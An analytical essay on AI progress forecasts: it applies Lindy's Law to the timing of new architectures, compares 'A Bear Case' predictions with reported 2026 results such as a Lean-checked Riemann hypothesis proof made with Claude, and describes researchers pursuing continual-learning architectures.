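The blogger Scott Alexander attacked step 3 in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026) by asking how long we should expect to wait for a new architecture. He used Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has.

The rule follows from the assumption that today is equally likely to fall anywhere in the gap between one advance and the next. Suppose the last advance came $t$ years ago. There is a 50% chance that at least half the gap has passed, in which case the remaining wait is at most $t$. There is a 25% chance that at least three quarters has passed, and then the wait is at most $t/3$. In general, the chance that the next advance comes within $x$ years is

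$$\frac{x}{t+x}$$

The transformer appeared nine years before Alexander wrote, which gives a 50% chance of an equally important advance within nine years and a 25% chance within three. For an advance as important as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the chance is 50% within 16 years and 25% within about five. He concludes that a person who thinks AGI needs an invention of either size should give it a 25% chance of arriving in the next three to five years.

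The result of Alexander's rule depends on which past advance counts as the last one of the right size. His own list of landmarks also includes chatbots trained with human feedback in 2022 and "chain of thought / test-time compute" in 2024, but he doesn't measure from either. The table applies his rule to five entries on the list.

| Last advance of the required size | Years before 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | Chance within 5 years |
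|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models, 2024 | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 71% |
| Chatbots trained with human feedback, 2022 | 4 | 1 year 4 months | 4 years | 56% |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 36% |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 5 years 4 months | 16 years | 24% |
| Multilayer perceptron, 1967 | 59 | About 20 years | 59 years | 8% |

If reasoning models rank with the transformer, the median wait falls from nine years to two. Ho and Berg's estimate supports that ranking, since they thought reasoning plausibly brought a larger gain than the transformer, at least on the tests they studied. If only changes to the network count, reasoning models don't qualify, because DeepSeek's R1 had the same architecture as its base model. Alexander can defend starting from 2017, because skeptics such as LeCun think the field went wrong with language models, and a better-trained language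 model wouldn't satisfy them. But this defense is about what reasoning models were built on, and applying the rule requires judging how large an advance they were.

Alexander answers two objections. One is that researchers find the easy ideas first, so each new one should take longer. He replies that fields also attract more researchers over time, which in practice has kept the time between advances about constant, and that AI has grown unusually fast. The other is step 4, the delay between an invention and its full use. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but he says companies spent most of that time scaling up and now have the chips to scale up a new design quickly.

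The rule has deeper problems. It can't be right just after an advance, when $t$ is close to zero and the rule implies that another is about to arrive. In 1970, three years after the multilayer perceptron, it would have given a median wait of three years, but the next landmark on Alexander's list came 40 years later. In 2016 it would have given six years, and the transformer came the next year. Today also may not be a random point in the gap between advances, because people discuss the future of AI most in the years after a big success, when most of the wait may still lie ahead.

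A different assumption would change the estimates for long waits more than those for short ones. If advances came at random, at an average rate of one every nine years, the time since the last one wouldn't affect the chance of another. There would be a 25% chance of another within 2.6 years, close to Alexander's estimate of three years. But the chance of waiting more than 50 years would be below 1%, compared with 15% under Lindy's Law.

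The next advance of the right size might also not be the one AGI requires, or AGI might require several, as a commenter on *A Bear Case* pointed out. Alexander's calculation is therefore weak evidence for any particular date. It is a better argument against step 3, because the need for a rare invention doesn't by itself make a wait of decades likely.

His other argument, which doesn't rely on the rule, is that new designs have tended to take over when the old one stopped turning extra compute into better results. As long as language models keep improving, companies have little reason to switch. If progress stalls, they will try the proposals they already have, and progress may continue at about the same rate with the next design. On this view, the trend in performance is a better guide than the history of designs. The argument assumes that a suitable proposal will be ready when companies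 need it. Byrnes would dispute that, since people have studied the brain for decades without finding the algorithm he has in mind.

### Checking *A Bear Case* against 2026

Ruthenis listed specific predictions and expected competing views to lose most of their credibility by the end of 2025. The table compares the main predictions with results from 2026.

| Prediction in March 2025 | Results by late 2026 |
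|---|---|
| Pre-training would bring only subtle improvements | OpenAI's loss fell slowly until February 2026, then about seven times as fast |
| Reinforcement learning would not help much outside tasks with easy checking | Open, though computer-checked proofs produced the most striking results |
| Longer chains of thought would probably not solve mathematics | A mathematician and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis |
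| Agents would keep losing their way on long tasks | The best models succeeded 80% of the time on cybersecurity tasks that take an expert about 14 hours |
| A different approach would appear, probably in the 2030s | Too early to judge |

Later evidence counts against the prediction about agents. Ruthenis argued that if language models had any real ability to act on their own, even the crude AutoGPT setup of 2023 would have revealed it. Later models pass a version of this test. METR found that Opus 4.5 did about as well in a bare loop as in Claude Code. Such simple loops had changed little since 2023, so the improvement must have come mostly from the model.

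Mathematics matters most, because Ruthenis wrote that solving it might invalidate the other predictions. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, and it was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the organizations behind Lean and its main library confirmed the proof the next day.

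This is only one theorem, but it was the most famous open problem in mathematics, and Ruthenis had expected much less. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, nevertheless thinks we can learn little about AGI from the result. He stresses that Alpöge guided the work for months. Alpöge and Claude also relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that people had spent years writing. Biology and business have nothing comparable. Marcus compares the proof to the 1997 victory of the chess computer Deep Blue, which didn't lead to much outside chess.

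Marcus is right that easy checking made the work possible, and this fits Ruthenis's prediction about reinforcement learning. The comparison with Deep Blue is weaker, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude also writes software. The system wasn't autonomous, since Alpöge guided it, but Ruthenis's doubts about mathematics weren't limited to autonomous systems.

Ruthenis also doubted that AI would produce new ways of thinking in mathematics, and that prediction has held up better so far. Marcus knew of no new technique or concept from the proof, and Landymore describes a version about 60,000 pages long that mathematicians couldn't follow. That may change, since the mathematician Michael Rubinstein has confirmed a version with only 76,000 lines of code.

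Little is public about the network itself. Dario Amodei wrote in 2025 that all current models used the basic transformer architecture, and neither Marcus nor Landymore mentions a new one in connection with the proof. If Claude is still a modified transformer, language models went further in mathematics than Ruthenis expected without a leap in design. If Anthropic has quietly made such a leap, it came well before the 2030s. The design of OpenAI's systems is also unclear, since reports that GPT-6 Astra loops its layers remain unconfirmed. The results of 2026 therefore show what a model, its software and a skilled person can do together, but not how much a new architecture contributed.

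The proof also weakens part of Byrnes's case. In 2025 he answered people who said that somebody would already have found a much better kind of AI if one existed. He argued that a valuable idea can stay hidden for a long time, since the Riemann hypothesis remained unproved despite a million-dollar prize. The 166 years before 2026 still support that point. But he also expected language models to remain ordinary research tools, comparable to a search engine, in the search for their replacement. Seventeen months later, a model helped prove the hypothesis, which goes well beyond what a search engine does. A new learning algorithm is harder to check than a proof, though, because someone has to train a model with it and see how well it performs.

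### New architectures from former OpenAI and Google researchers

Some of the people who built today's models are now looking for a replacement. Jerry Tworek worked on reinforcement learning at OpenAI and thought in 2024 that scaling it up might produce AGI by 2025. Rohan Anil helped lead pre-training for Google's Gemini models. They have founded a company, Core Automation, and 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026) describes their reasons.

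Tworek's main complaint is that models stop learning after release. Researchers design training tasks for the skills they want and then test the model on similar tasks, so scores rise faster than reliability in ordinary use. A model that fails at something new doesn't learn from the failure until people collect examples and train it again. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, drew a similar conclusion from the effort companies put into teaching models to use particular programs, such as Excel. He argued that this effort is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI isn't close if they won't.

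A model can already adapt after release in two ways, but Tworek finds both inadequate. It can use new information in its prompt, but space is limited and the information is lost when the software shortens the history or starts a new session. Developers can also keep fine-tuning the weights, but this takes a lot of data and computation, and new training can overwrite old skills (catastrophic forgetting). Tworek instead wants the architecture itself to include a procedure for deciding which experiences to keep and how to combine them with what the model has already learned.

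Anil adds that transformers, with a few dozen to about a hundred layers, don't compute deeply enough. He regards chain of thought as a slow, compute-heavy workaround for this weakness. Looped transformers, which were made by modifying the transformer, already address this complaint. He also wants a design that suits pre-training and reinforcement learning together and runs efficiently on real chips, since a better architecture is useless in practice otherwise.

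Core Automation doesn't insist on abandoning the transformer. If it succeeds by adding a learning procedure to a transformer, anyone applying Alexander's rule would again have to judge whether that is an advance of the same size.

Others expect to solve the problem sooner and with less change. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Amodei said that continual learning, the ability to keep learning after release, might be easier than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Core Automation's founders still saw no simple, reliable method that August. A reader of Byrnes's discussion suggested a possible route called Doc-to-LoRA, a method from the company Sakana in which a second network turns a document directly into a low-rank adapter. Byrnes doesn't count this as real continual learning. He thinks that when a system repeatedly collects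 data and retrains a language model, its ability to learn comes from the program running that loop, not from what the model learned by imitation.
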